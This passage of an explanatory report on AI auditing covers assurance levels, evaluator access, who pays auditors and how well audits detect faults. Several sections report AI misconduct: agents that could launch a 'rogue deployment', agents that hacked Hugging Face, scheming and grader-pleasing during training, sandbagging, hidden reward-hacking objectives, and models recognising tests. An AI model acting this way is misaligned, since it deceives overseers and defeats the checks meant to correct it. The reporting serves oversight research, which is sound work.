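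As with product certificates, it is hard to decide which changes should require a new audit. The authors acknowledge that nobody has agreed how much more capable a model must become before it needs one. Auditors also can't yet rely on detecting changes from outside. Techniques for recognising altered weights from a model's answers are new, and researchers have done little work on detecting changes to its filters or standing instructions.

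### AEF-1 and the limits on evaluators

Developers and outside evaluators usually negotiate confidential contracts, so if an evaluator reports finding no serious danger, readers may not know whether it had two days or two months for its evaluation, or whether the developer removed pages from the report.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, wrote a standard called AEF-1 to deal with this. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, promised "a new standard for independent evaluations" in *AI Evaluator Forum*, its invitation to the forum's public launch. According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose who they are, the scope of their work, the limits on their access, any constraints on publication, and any conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. Their payment should not depend on the results, and they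 should be free to choose their own methods and decide what counts as a failure.

An evaluator who discloses having had only two days with a model may still have learned very little about it. But the disclosure lets readers discount the result, and a developer that gives poor access has to accept that the published report will mention it. AEF-1 is written for evaluations, so an auditor who follows it still needs criteria from somewhere else.

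### What outside evaluators do now

Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access to frontier models as ordinary users. A few had more, including the American and British government institutes and two private evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, but even they seldom had more than a few weeks before a model's release. Evaluators also struggled with strict limits on the number of prompts and with developers who updated a model halfway through the tests. Developers' own reports on new models sometimes mentioned outside testers without naming them. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk that the company's models might sabotage its work among the first AAL-1 audits.

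METR, a non-profit organisation, has since piloted a broader assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers misalignment, the risk that these agents would act against their developers' intentions. The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March. According to its *Progress Report March* (2026), METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to confidential information, including how the companies used those models.

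METR concluded that the agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. It also stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. This disclosure is useful because it lets readers judge how much the redactions matter without seeing the redacted material.

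The pilot is good evidence that audits should cover what happens inside developers. METR concluded that agents that only the companies' staff were using plausibly had the ability to start a rogue deployment. Nobody could have reached that conclusion by testing public chatbots, though it is not evidence that any agent has started such a deployment.

In the AAL scheme, METR's pilot seems to fall between the first two levels. It covered far more than the single system examined in an AAL-1 audit, but it lasted only a month, and an AAL-2 audit takes several. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 audits to be possible by mid-2026. As of December, no published audit appears to be labeled AAL-2.

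METR's next investigation shows how a developer can narrow an inquiry. AI agents running on an OpenAI model had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. But MINT Research reports that the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. On the day METR published its findings in August, OpenAI disclosed that complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the model. The investigators could therefore explain much of what the agents had done but could not check OpenAI's explanation for it.

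According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since said that investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents to carry out a full investigation.

Apollo Research wants outsiders to examine training runs even when nothing has gone wrong. A model might begin scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals) midway through training and stop showing signs of it before release. Apollo proposes three tiers of access. Evaluators would first get access to intermediate versions of the model, then to the training data and records of the model's behaviour in training, and finally to the developer's decisions about any warning signs.

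An Apollo experiment gives this proposal some support. Apollo took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training and taught them that the people who wanted a task done and the system grading it had different preferences. In one scenario about breaking a promise, an earlier version sided with the grader 40% of the time and a later version did so 87% of the time. The result shows that such tendencies can change a great deal during training, but not that a released model has hidden them.

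Developers began offering more access in the autumn. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said they would welcome outside evaluators with access like that of employees. In response, a letter backed by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, set out conditions for the arrangement, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). Anthropic started giving a METR team such access in October, and also uses SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Under a voluntary accord with the White House, six companies are due to hire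 outside auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

Staff-like access resembles one part of AAL-3, the suggestion that auditors be embedded in the company. But an AAL-3 auditor could also examine anything it considered relevant, and the developer would not pay for the audit. Staff-like access does not give an auditor that authority, since most employees cannot, for example, demand the minutes of a board meeting.

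Access also does not settle what evaluators may publish. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), which summarises a Reuters investigation, says that both companies tried to control the publication of independent audits. Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts that protect confidential information. Some review is reasonable, because a report could contain trade secrets or instructions useful to attackers. But a company may also be able to use that review to remove embarrassing findings. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors should attest that the published summary is fair, and that an arbitrator should settle disputes over redactions.

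### Cost, leaks and too few auditors

The estimated prices are high for an audit but small relative to a frontier developer's revenue. From 2028, an Illinois law that AVERI endorsed will require annual independent audits of frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. For a company at that threshold, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue and a $5 million audit 1%. The developer's engineers must also spend time on the audit, which the developer may mind more than the fee. Brundage and colleagues reply that the level of assurance should depend on the risk, and that automation may reduce the cost. They also want nearly every frontier developer to take part, because otherwise careless companies could save money by skipping the audits that their more careful rivals pay for.

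Leaks are a more serious worry. Each auditor with access to a model's weights is another person who could lose or steal them, and at least two frontier developers have already had research secrets stolen. The paper recommends background checks, legal penalties and monitored computers on the developer's premises. It also recommends dividing the most sensitive information among several auditors, so that no single person could leak all of it.

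Normally, an outside tester has to send its questions to the developer's computers, where the developer could read them and train a model to answer them. If the developer instead gave the tester the model's weights, the tester could copy them. In the summer of 2026, AVERI and Google DeepMind tested a technical remedy for both problems. Google DeepMind (2026) calls the test the first "double-blind" evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model.

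AVERI and Google used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that the computer's operator cannot read. Each side first approved the code that would run there, with restrictions on any parts it could not inspect. The encrypted questions and the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, then went into the enclave. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers, and it gave Google a confidential report. The software came from a non-profit developer. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used it for a second evaluation with its own questions.

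The pilot showed that the method can work on a real commercial model, but AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent, because it could not inspect all of Google's code and Google's own services verified what had run in the enclave. The model also fitted on a single chip, unlike the largest frontier models. MINT Research reports that the computing added less than 5% to the cost of a run, by the chip maker's measurements. It says the legal agreements and code review were the expensive part. An enclave cannot protect what an auditor learns from interviewing an engineer or reading the minutes of a release meeting.

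The shortage of auditors is harder to solve with technology. Few people understand frontier models, security and audit methods, and many of these people own shares in the developers. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares directly and make everyone else on the team disclose theirs. They would still let recent employees of a developer work on narrow technical tasks. They also want to recruit academics, including graduate students, and to set up an accreditation programme for auditors.

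These measures would bring in more people, but they would still need methods that work. Krywko (2026) points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. The small pool of evaluators also creates a political problem. According to Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on AI risk. Whether or not the criticism is fair, a government that distrusts one evaluator will have few others to choose from.

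### Who needs which level, and against what criteria

The assurance levels are still too vague for a regulator to apply. Brundage and colleagues do not settle which companies need which level. They suggest that the "most advanced" developers might be those that had a system within three months of the state of the art in the past year. But two competent analysts could easily disagree about whether a model is two months behind or four, and the answer might decide whether its developer needs a $1 million audit. Brundage and colleagues describe the levels as preliminary, and they want pilots to test them and a proposed overseer of auditors to define them more precisely.

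Even if the levels were defined more precisely, auditors would not have enough criteria. The paper acknowledges that no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for frontier AI, and that most current laws only require a developer to have a safety policy. Under such a law, the developer in effect writes its own criteria, much as a company sets its own objectives under ISO/IEC 42001. If the policy promises to test new models for cyberattacks "where appropriate", even an AAL-4 audit could confirm only that the company had decided when such tests were appropriate.

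## The case for auditors whom the audited company neither chooses nor pays

Suppose the vendor of the retailer's applicant-screening tool wants an audit. It gets quotes from three firms, hires one, agrees with it on what to examine and reads the draft report before anyone else. If the vendor dislikes the result, it can hire a different firm next year, and the auditor knows this. Rejected applicants have the most to lose from a faulty tool, but nobody has asked them what the auditor should look for.

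Some researchers and campaigners think that an audit mainly protects the company being audited when that company chooses and pays the auditor. The company gets a document to show customers, regulators and perhaps a court, and it can leave awkward questions out of the audit's scope. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) repeats an earlier warning about "audit-washing", in which powerful interests use audits to look accountable without being so. These critics want someone other than the company to choose and pay the auditor, and the people at risk to have a say in what the auditor examines.

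Supporters of independent audits often cite HireVue, which sells automated assessments of job candidates. The company hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit one of these assessments. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that ORCAA reviewed documentation but did not independently evaluate HireVue's data or models. HireVue set the scope of the audit, handled the publicity and made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read the report. It later announced changes, including an end to facial analysis. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) notes that the changes came only after a privacy group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency.

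The critics also dispute what to call an auditor hired by the company it audits. Under ISO's definitions, an independent firm hired this way is a third party. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), which argues that Europe needs audits by researchers and civil society, classes hired consultancies, including the four largest accounting firms, as second parties. Birhane and colleagues go further and call any auditor that has a contract with the company "internal". The choice of term reflects a disagreement about whether an auditor can be independent of a client that pays it.

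Many established audit systems rely on auditors whom the audited company chooses and pays. Raji and colleagues compared 13 American audit schemes outside AI and classed ten as third-party. In six of these, including those for company accounts, organic food and children's products, the company chooses and pays the auditor. In the other four, including those for nursing homes and clinical trials, a regulator does both. All six company-paid schemes require auditors to be accredited, and all ten give them access to confidential information. AI audits often lack both safeguards. Raji and colleagues warn that if a company that chooses and pays its auditor also controls the audit's scope and the auditor's access, and has little obligation to act on the results, the third-party audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from a company auditing itself.

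Raji and colleagues also collected evidence that fees affect judgement. Car owners who can choose their emissions tester favour lenient ones, and testing stations pass more cars that should fail when they have more services to sell. In a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, auditors were more lenient with sites they had inspected before. Making auditors rotate between clients has had mixed results, partly because a new auditor needs time to understand the client. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that their selection of evidence from many fields is incomplete.

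### Which audits had consequences

Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with examples from journalism, campaign groups, government, law firms and consultancies. They judged that journalists' audits had the greatest effect. Reporting by ProPublica and The Markup contributed to a settlement in which the US Justice Department required Facebook to stop using an audience-selection tool for housing advertisements. It also helped end use of an algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients for liver transplants. Campaign groups and regulators often got results too. The American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction against algorithmic welfare cuts for people with developmental disabilities in Idaho, and Britain's data protection regulator fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data. The effects of the three consultancies in the review were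 mostly unclear.

This comparison favours journalists in two ways. The review covered two of the most prominent outlets, which probably have more successes than most. Consultancies often work in confidence, so a client may have fixed a serious fault without telling anyone. Birhane and colleagues also define an audit broadly enough to include work that ends in a lawsuit, and in the Idaho case a judge stopped the cuts.

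The academic studies suggest that independence alone does not make an audit effective. Many academics had no contract with the company they examined, yet their work often had no clear effect. Birhane and colleagues conclude that the type of auditor matters less than the audit's goals, target, scope and communication. Audits tended to achieve more when the auditors named a specific product and demanded a specific change.

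### What auditors say about their clients

For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed 152 people connected with AI auditing and interviewed ten leading figures. Fifty-six of the respondents had taken part in an audit. Four in five auditors had recommended changes that the companies did not make. Of the 43 who answered a question about unmet needs, 28 lacked a commitment from the company to fix problems within a set time, and 16 could not publish a report.

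Cathy O'Neil, who runs ORCAA, told the researchers that she could not demand disclosure of audit results because clients "simply won't hire me". A law requiring every company to disclose its audit results would solve her problem, since clients could no longer avoid disclosure by choosing another auditor. In the survey, 82% of respondents supported mandatory disclosure of at least some results.

Auditors also seldom seem to consult the people at risk. About 41% said involving them was critical, but only two auditors supplied documents showing they had done so. Consultation might have changed the audit of the retailer's customer-service agent. A charity for victims of domestic violence would probably ask very early whether the agent could disclose an address. An auditor who started from the retailer's objectives might instead measure how quickly the agent answered.

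Raji and colleagues propose a national system for reporting harm from algorithms, so that complaints help decide what gets audited. In American nursing homes, complaints have predicted how well a home does at later inspections. But people in poor and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report problems such as bad roads, so auditors who rely only on complaints may neglect those neighbourhoods. A rejected job applicant may also not know that an AI tool was involved.

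The survey used a small, mostly American sample from before ChatGPT, and Raji and colleagues' paper is equally old. Researchers have since applied the argument to the newest systems. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues warned that frontier AI auditing could become "rubber stamping" if auditors compete for contracts from the companies they evaluate. Ghanem and Al-Bander's 2026 grading of auditors' independence reflects the same concern. Meanwhile, companies are building their own audit market. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes it as driven largely by traditional auditors, standards work, share prices and venture capital, and urges researchers to ask whose idea of auditing will prevail.

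### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that changing auditors' incentives can work comes from factories in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution and reported to the state regulator. In 2009 and 2010, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

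They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly put about half under new rules. The other half carried on as before. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and a plant could not refuse its auditor.
- A central pool paid each auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The auditors knew that these back-checks could happen.
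- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so some auditors probably did not take all the readings they reported.

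To measure how false the reports were, the researchers also back-checked a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported roughly 85% of readings as within the legal limits, but only 56% of the back-check readings were. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. For particulates, an air pollutant, 73% of auditors' readings fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit. Only 19% of back-check readings fell in that range, and 59% were over the limit.

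The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The gap between auditors and back-checks shrank from 29 percentage points to about five. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more violations at the plants under the new rules, which makes it unlikely that the reform succeeded only by attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the experiment, describes this as a 28% cut. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, so honest reports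 exposed the worst polluters to the most severe punishment.

The average also depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They considered the high readings genuine because the same plants had records of violations.

The experiment introduced the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at plants under the new rules just as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The critics of AI audits can therefore cite Gujarat as evidence for changing auditors' incentives as a whole, but not as evidence that independent selection and payment would have worked without back-checks and bonuses.

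### What carries over to AI

An AI auditor who wants repeat business has the same reason as an auditor in Gujarat to please the client. Back-checks could also work well for AI, and may be easier than in a factory. If the vendor keeps a copy of the version the auditor tested, a second team can rerun a fifth of the tests without visiting anyone. The team would have to repeat each test several times, but it could catch an auditor who had invented results.

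An auditor's judgement is harder to check than a measurement. The limit for particulates was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and auditors and back-checkers measured them the same way. An AI audit can have equally clear criteria, such as "the agent never discloses another customer's address". But if the criterion is that a hiring tool should be "fair", two honest auditors may disagree, and a back-check cannot show which of them is right.

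Random assignment also needs many auditors who can do the same job. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year and 34 in the second, mostly auditing textile plants. Only a few organisations can examine a frontier model in depth, and several already work with the main developers. Choosing among them at random would stop a developer from picking its favourite, but the chosen auditor might still hope to work for that developer later.

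Gujarat's rules also specified which pollutants to measure. An AI company that chooses what is audited can get a favourable report without any false findings, by picking its best product or the claim that is easiest to support. Assigning an honest auditor at random would not prevent this, so a reform for AI would also have to take the choice of scope away from the company.

Finally, accurate reports reduced pollution because the regulator could act on them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten. No authority currently has to approve the retailer's customer-service agent, so a bad report might lead only to embarrassment. 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, says the reform also benefited from court-monitored regulation, citizen activism and broad agreement that the old system had failed. AI companies and their auditors have reached no such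 agreement. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

### Who could pay

Choosing an auditor and paying one are separate powers, and a company can have either without the other. After the experiment, Gujarat extended random assignment across the state. According to J-PAL, software has assigned the auditors since 2015, and plants have paid a fixed price. This keeps plants from shopping for a lenient auditor or bargaining over the fee.

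| Who pays | Who chooses the auditor | Where |
|---|---|---|
| The audited company | The company | Company accounts, organic food and most AI audits |
| The audited company, at a fixed price | A random draw | Gujarat since 2015 |
| A common fund | A random draw | The Gujarat experiment |
| The state | A public agency | American nursing homes |
| An insurer or business customers | Probably whoever pays | Proposals for frontier AI |

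An industry levy could finance a common fund for AI audits. Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could pay for many more audits than happen now. Whoever ran the fund would also need to be independent of the developers, because a body they controlled could favour auditors who were lenient with all of them. The experiment did not test a levy, because the researchers had raised the money themselves.

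Brundage and colleagues call insurers "natural principals" for auditing services because they need accurate estimates of risk. Two of the paper's many authors work for AIUC, the company behind AIUC-1. An insurer has a stake only in the losses it covers, so it loses nothing if a hiring tool unfairly rejects thousands of people who never find out or sue.

State auditors do not need to please a client, but they can lack staff or overlook a problem, so public audits also benefit from outside critics. The American standards agency NIST regularly tested face recognition systems but did not measure how accuracy differed between demographic groups until 2019, after outside researchers had published an audit called Gender Shades. NIST then found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

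Business customers could also share the cost of auditing an AI model they all depend on. They want to know whether the model works, but like insurers, they may care less about harm to other people. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular way of funding audits because there is so little evidence on how the alternatives perform.

### Can an outsider see enough?

Defenders of company-paid audits reply that an outsider without a contract sees too little. This is often true of journalists and academics. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying how it delivers ads. A journalist interviewed by Costanza-Chock and colleagues said the biggest barrier was "probably legal", because an American anti-hacking law might cover automated collection of public data.

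A contract does not guarantee access either. In the 2022 survey, 58% of auditors working under contract lacked access they needed to data or technical parts of the system, compared with 50% of those without a contract. The groups had at most 16 and 11 people, so the difference means little. None of the in-house auditors reported this problem.

The critics want auditors to have a legal right of access. A nursing home inspector does not need an invitation from the home, and Gujarat's auditors could enter plants that had not chosen them. For AI, Raji and colleagues suggest access through an intermediary. NIST tests face recognition through a special interface, so companies can take part without giving their models away. Such testing protects trade secrets, but it mainly shows how a system behaves rather than how the company trained it or decided to release it.

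A legal right of access would not make a company cooperate. When social scientists tried to work with Facebook's data under an agreement, they faced delays and received incomplete data with no clear guide to what it meant. A company might be even less forthcoming with an auditor it did not want. The law would need penalties for obstruction, and the auditor would need enough expertise to notice missing material.

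But access that a company grants voluntarily also compromises the independence of evaluators, even those who accept no fee. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators may feel pressure to soften their findings because they need the developer's cooperation to see its next model.

### Would disclosure and cooling-off periods be enough?

A milder reform would let companies keep hiring their auditors, but under stricter rules. Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of auditors' financial relationships, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. ISO/IEC 42006 already has conflict-of-interest rules of this kind for certification bodies. These measures are easier to introduce than a new payment system, and they let companies choose an auditor with the right expertise.

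Cooling-off periods stop auditors from judging their own recent work or taking a job with a client straight after approving its product, but they do not affect an audit firm's wish to keep the client next year. Disclosure makes that interest visible to readers, which helps only if they can act on it. The vendor's customers may be happy with a lenient audit of the screening tool, and rejected applicants may never see the report.

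The old system in Gujarat shows how little such safeguards can achieve without enforcement. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose their certification for false reports. Yet the false reports continued, and the regulator's review of them was mostly a formality. Regulators, plants and auditors all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Stricter enforcement might have helped, but the regulator would have learned little from disclosure alone.

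Raji and colleagues propose an oversight board that could discipline auditors, make them rotate between companies and stop them from selling other services to the companies they audit. They also propose a register of every audit report, with at least a summary available to the public or to approved readers. A vendor that disliked its first audit could still pay for a second, but anyone checking the register would find both.

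## Whether an audit can find what is wrong with a system

Changing who pays auditors can make them more willing to report faults, but they still have to find the faults first. All five approaches to auditing AI assume that a competent auditor with enough access will detect a serious fault. Researchers have begun to test this assumption by planting faults in models and counting how many the auditors find. Detection rates depend heavily on the kind of fault, and some are low.

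### What random tests can catch

Suppose the retailer's agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance, in each conversation, of promising a refund that the policy excludes. An auditor who runs 3,000 test conversations has a 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of missing the fault, and so a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With 300 tests, the chance of seeing it is only 26%.

It takes about 92,000 prompts to have a 99.99% chance of seeing a failure that occurs on 0.01% of prompts. Even professionals can get this calculation wrong. In AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), a co-founder of the testing company Guardrails AI writes that it takes about 10,000 prompts, but that many would give only a 63% chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰).

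The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose the agent makes its mistake only in conversations of more than 30 messages, and in one in 20 of those, and that 2% of real conversations are that long. Customers still encounter the mistake once in 1,000 conversations. But if only three of the auditor's 3,000 test conversations are long, the chance of catching it falls from 95% to 14%. If none are long, the chance is zero, however many short conversations the auditor adds. An auditor who suspected that long conversations were the problem could get back to 95% by testing 59 of them.

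The address leak is triggered even more rarely, because few honest customers enter someone else's order number. Random testing would probably never reveal it, but an auditor who thought of trying another customer's number would see it at once. Finding faults like this depends far more on the auditor's idea of what might go wrong than on the number of tests.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, has published guidance for outside evaluators. *Best Practice* (2026) recommends that the prompts, conversation style and difficulty of tests match real use as closely as is practical. It covers automated tests of models but not red-teaming, and it refers readers elsewhere for tests of agents. An auditor of the retailer's agent would therefore need other guidance for the most important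 tests.

The same network has some evidence that it matters whether agents are tested on tasks or only in conversation. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the network's members gave two AI agents tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information, with simulated tools to carry them out. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the two agents' best pass rates in any language were about 57% and 35%, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise that used conversations. The exercises used different models and data, and an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task, so the gap is not a precise measure of danger. But an auditor who had only chatted with these agents could easily have judged them too favorably.

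### What each kind of access adds

An auditor who can inspect a system's internal workings does not need to rely on guessing the right question to ask it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) details what different kinds of access allow auditors to do.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Ask test questions and try attacks |
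| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Use that information to guide attacks |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to retrain the model | Search systematically for harmful inputs, study the model's internal workings and bring out suppressed abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results | Choose better tests and trace faults to their causes |

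Gradients show how a small change to the input would change the output. An auditor who has them can calculate which changes to a prompt push the model towards a harmful answer, instead of trying thousands of prompts blindly. Retraining the model also helps the auditor, because developers often suppress dangerous abilities without removing them, and a few new training examples can bring those abilities back.

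Casper and colleagues point out that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions. Queries can show that a fault exists but not that it is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. An auditor with black-box access can only compare answers, while one with white-box access can also check whether the model's activations contain any trace of the user's politics. If no classifier can find one, that is stronger evidence that the model does not tailor its answers to the user's politics. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are still imperfect.

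Outside-the-box access would be most useful for the retailer, because a programmer who read the order-lookup tool's code might notice within an hour that it never checks who is asking.

Access to data matters too, especially for the tool that screens job applicants. To find out whether it rejects more women than men, an auditor needs to know its decisions and the applicants' sex. *Access Denied* (2025) concludes that independent auditors still struggle to get the data they need to calculate even basic measures of this kind reliably. Companies could release statistics with strong privacy protection instead of individual records, but the auditor would lose detail, perhaps including how the tool treats older women.

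*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access, which provides evidence about the actual system, works for any type of model and carries less risk than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument that auditors should have more than the minimum. However, the paper goes too far when it says that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system would behave, since that would be true only if the system behaved the same way under test as in practice.

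### Experiments with planted faults

When an auditor reports three faults in a real model, nobody knows how many others the auditor missed. Researchers get around this by training a model to have a particular fault and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model the aim of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the developers want. They also trained it not to reveal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered the aim, so auditors can sometimes find a fault that a model conceals. But the experiment included no sound models as decoys, so it could not measure how often the teams would have reported a fault in a model that had none.

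*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which one team prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, meaning they deliberately did badly on some tests, and the other three were sound models included as decoys. An audit team of three or four people then spent up to 160 person-hours questioning the models, reading their answers and examining their internal activity. The auditors judged only one of the five correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and accusing all three sound ones. After up to 80 more hours, in which they could also retrain the models, they had two of the five right, slightly fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

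The models' makers were trying to fool the auditors, so these faults may have been harder to find than ones that arise by accident. One team and five models are also too few to give a reliable detection rate. More encouragingly, retraining on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the sound models as well, so an improvement did not reliably show that a model had been sandbagging.

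Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with an AI agent as the auditor. They made 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. The models usually denied the behaviour when asked. The auditing agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses about the planted behaviour at the end of each attempt.

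With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the planted behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write openings for many different texts, which the audited model then continued outside the usual chat format. Some other tools lowered the success rate. For example, it fell to 22.3% when the researchers altered the model's activations to make it more honest, partly because the model often reported faults it did not have.

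The tools' success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted a behaviour. When a model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of attempts. When a model had learned it from examples and then been trained to conceal it, using the stronger of two methods, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which of these models a faulty frontier model would resemble, so neither figure can serve as a detection rate for real audits.

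The results also complicate the case for white-box access. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models but reduced it slightly on those with the strongest concealment training. The best black-box tools did better overall. This was partly because the agent made poor use of the evidence it had. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that produced the expected test results without solving the problem. A white-box tool found signs of this in the model's activations, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding.

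Brundage and colleagues give auditors more access at each higher AI Assurance Level. The experiment suggests that more access will help only if auditors have the skill to use it. The experiment does not show that an ordinary customer's access is enough, because the best tool needed to prompt the model in a way that a normal chat window does not allow.

The task was easier than a real audit because it allowed ten guesses, whereas an auditor who reported nine false faults along with one real one would soon lose clients. But the researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a more capable auditor would probably do better. They also expect agents to get better at using the tools. Researchers can repeat the experiment with each new agent, and planted faults could also help examine human auditors.

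### When a model recognises a test

Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that frontier models can detect when someone is evaluating them and behave differently as a result. A model might refuse a dangerous request in what looks like a safety test but comply in what looks like ordinary work. In that case, 3,000 tests without a failure would show only how the model behaves in tests, and another 3,000 would not show how it behaves in ordinary work.

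Auditors can make their tests look more like ordinary use, or study records of real conversations. They can also look for evidence inside the model, though neither of the planted-fault experiments with white-box tools found these methods dependable. The risk that a system will recognise a test affects some parts of an audit much more than others. The retailer's order-lookup tool is ordinary software and cannot recognise a test, so an auditor who finds that it rejects a neighbour's order number can trust the result. An auditor who finds that a frontier model seems unable to help with a cyberattack has more reason to doubt the result.

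### Missed faults and false alarms

An auditor can also see a fault and fail to recognise it, especially when an AI model grades the tests. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured how well an AI auditor found errors in code written by another company's model. Hidden tests showed which code was faulty. After eight readings, the auditor had found 30% of the faulty code and wrongly flagged 16% of the correct code.

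Suppose an AI grader with the same error rates read the 3,000 conversations in the refund example. About three would contain the fault, and the grader would catch one of them on average. It would also flag about 480 good conversations, and someone would have to check them all. Ghanem and Al-Bander sensibly say that auditors whose performance has been measured should state their false-alarm rate as well as their ability to detect faults.

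Simple programs can do some of this work better. Dong also tested a program that checked whether the numbers in scientific reports matched their sources. It flagged all 49 inconsistent reports, but none of 25 fabricated reports whose numbers were consistent. The AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25. An auditor of the retailer's agent could use a similar program to compare every promised refund with the payment records. The program would miss a refund that broke the policy but appeared correctly in the records, so a person or an AI model would still need to read the conversations.

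### Singapore's pilot with real applications

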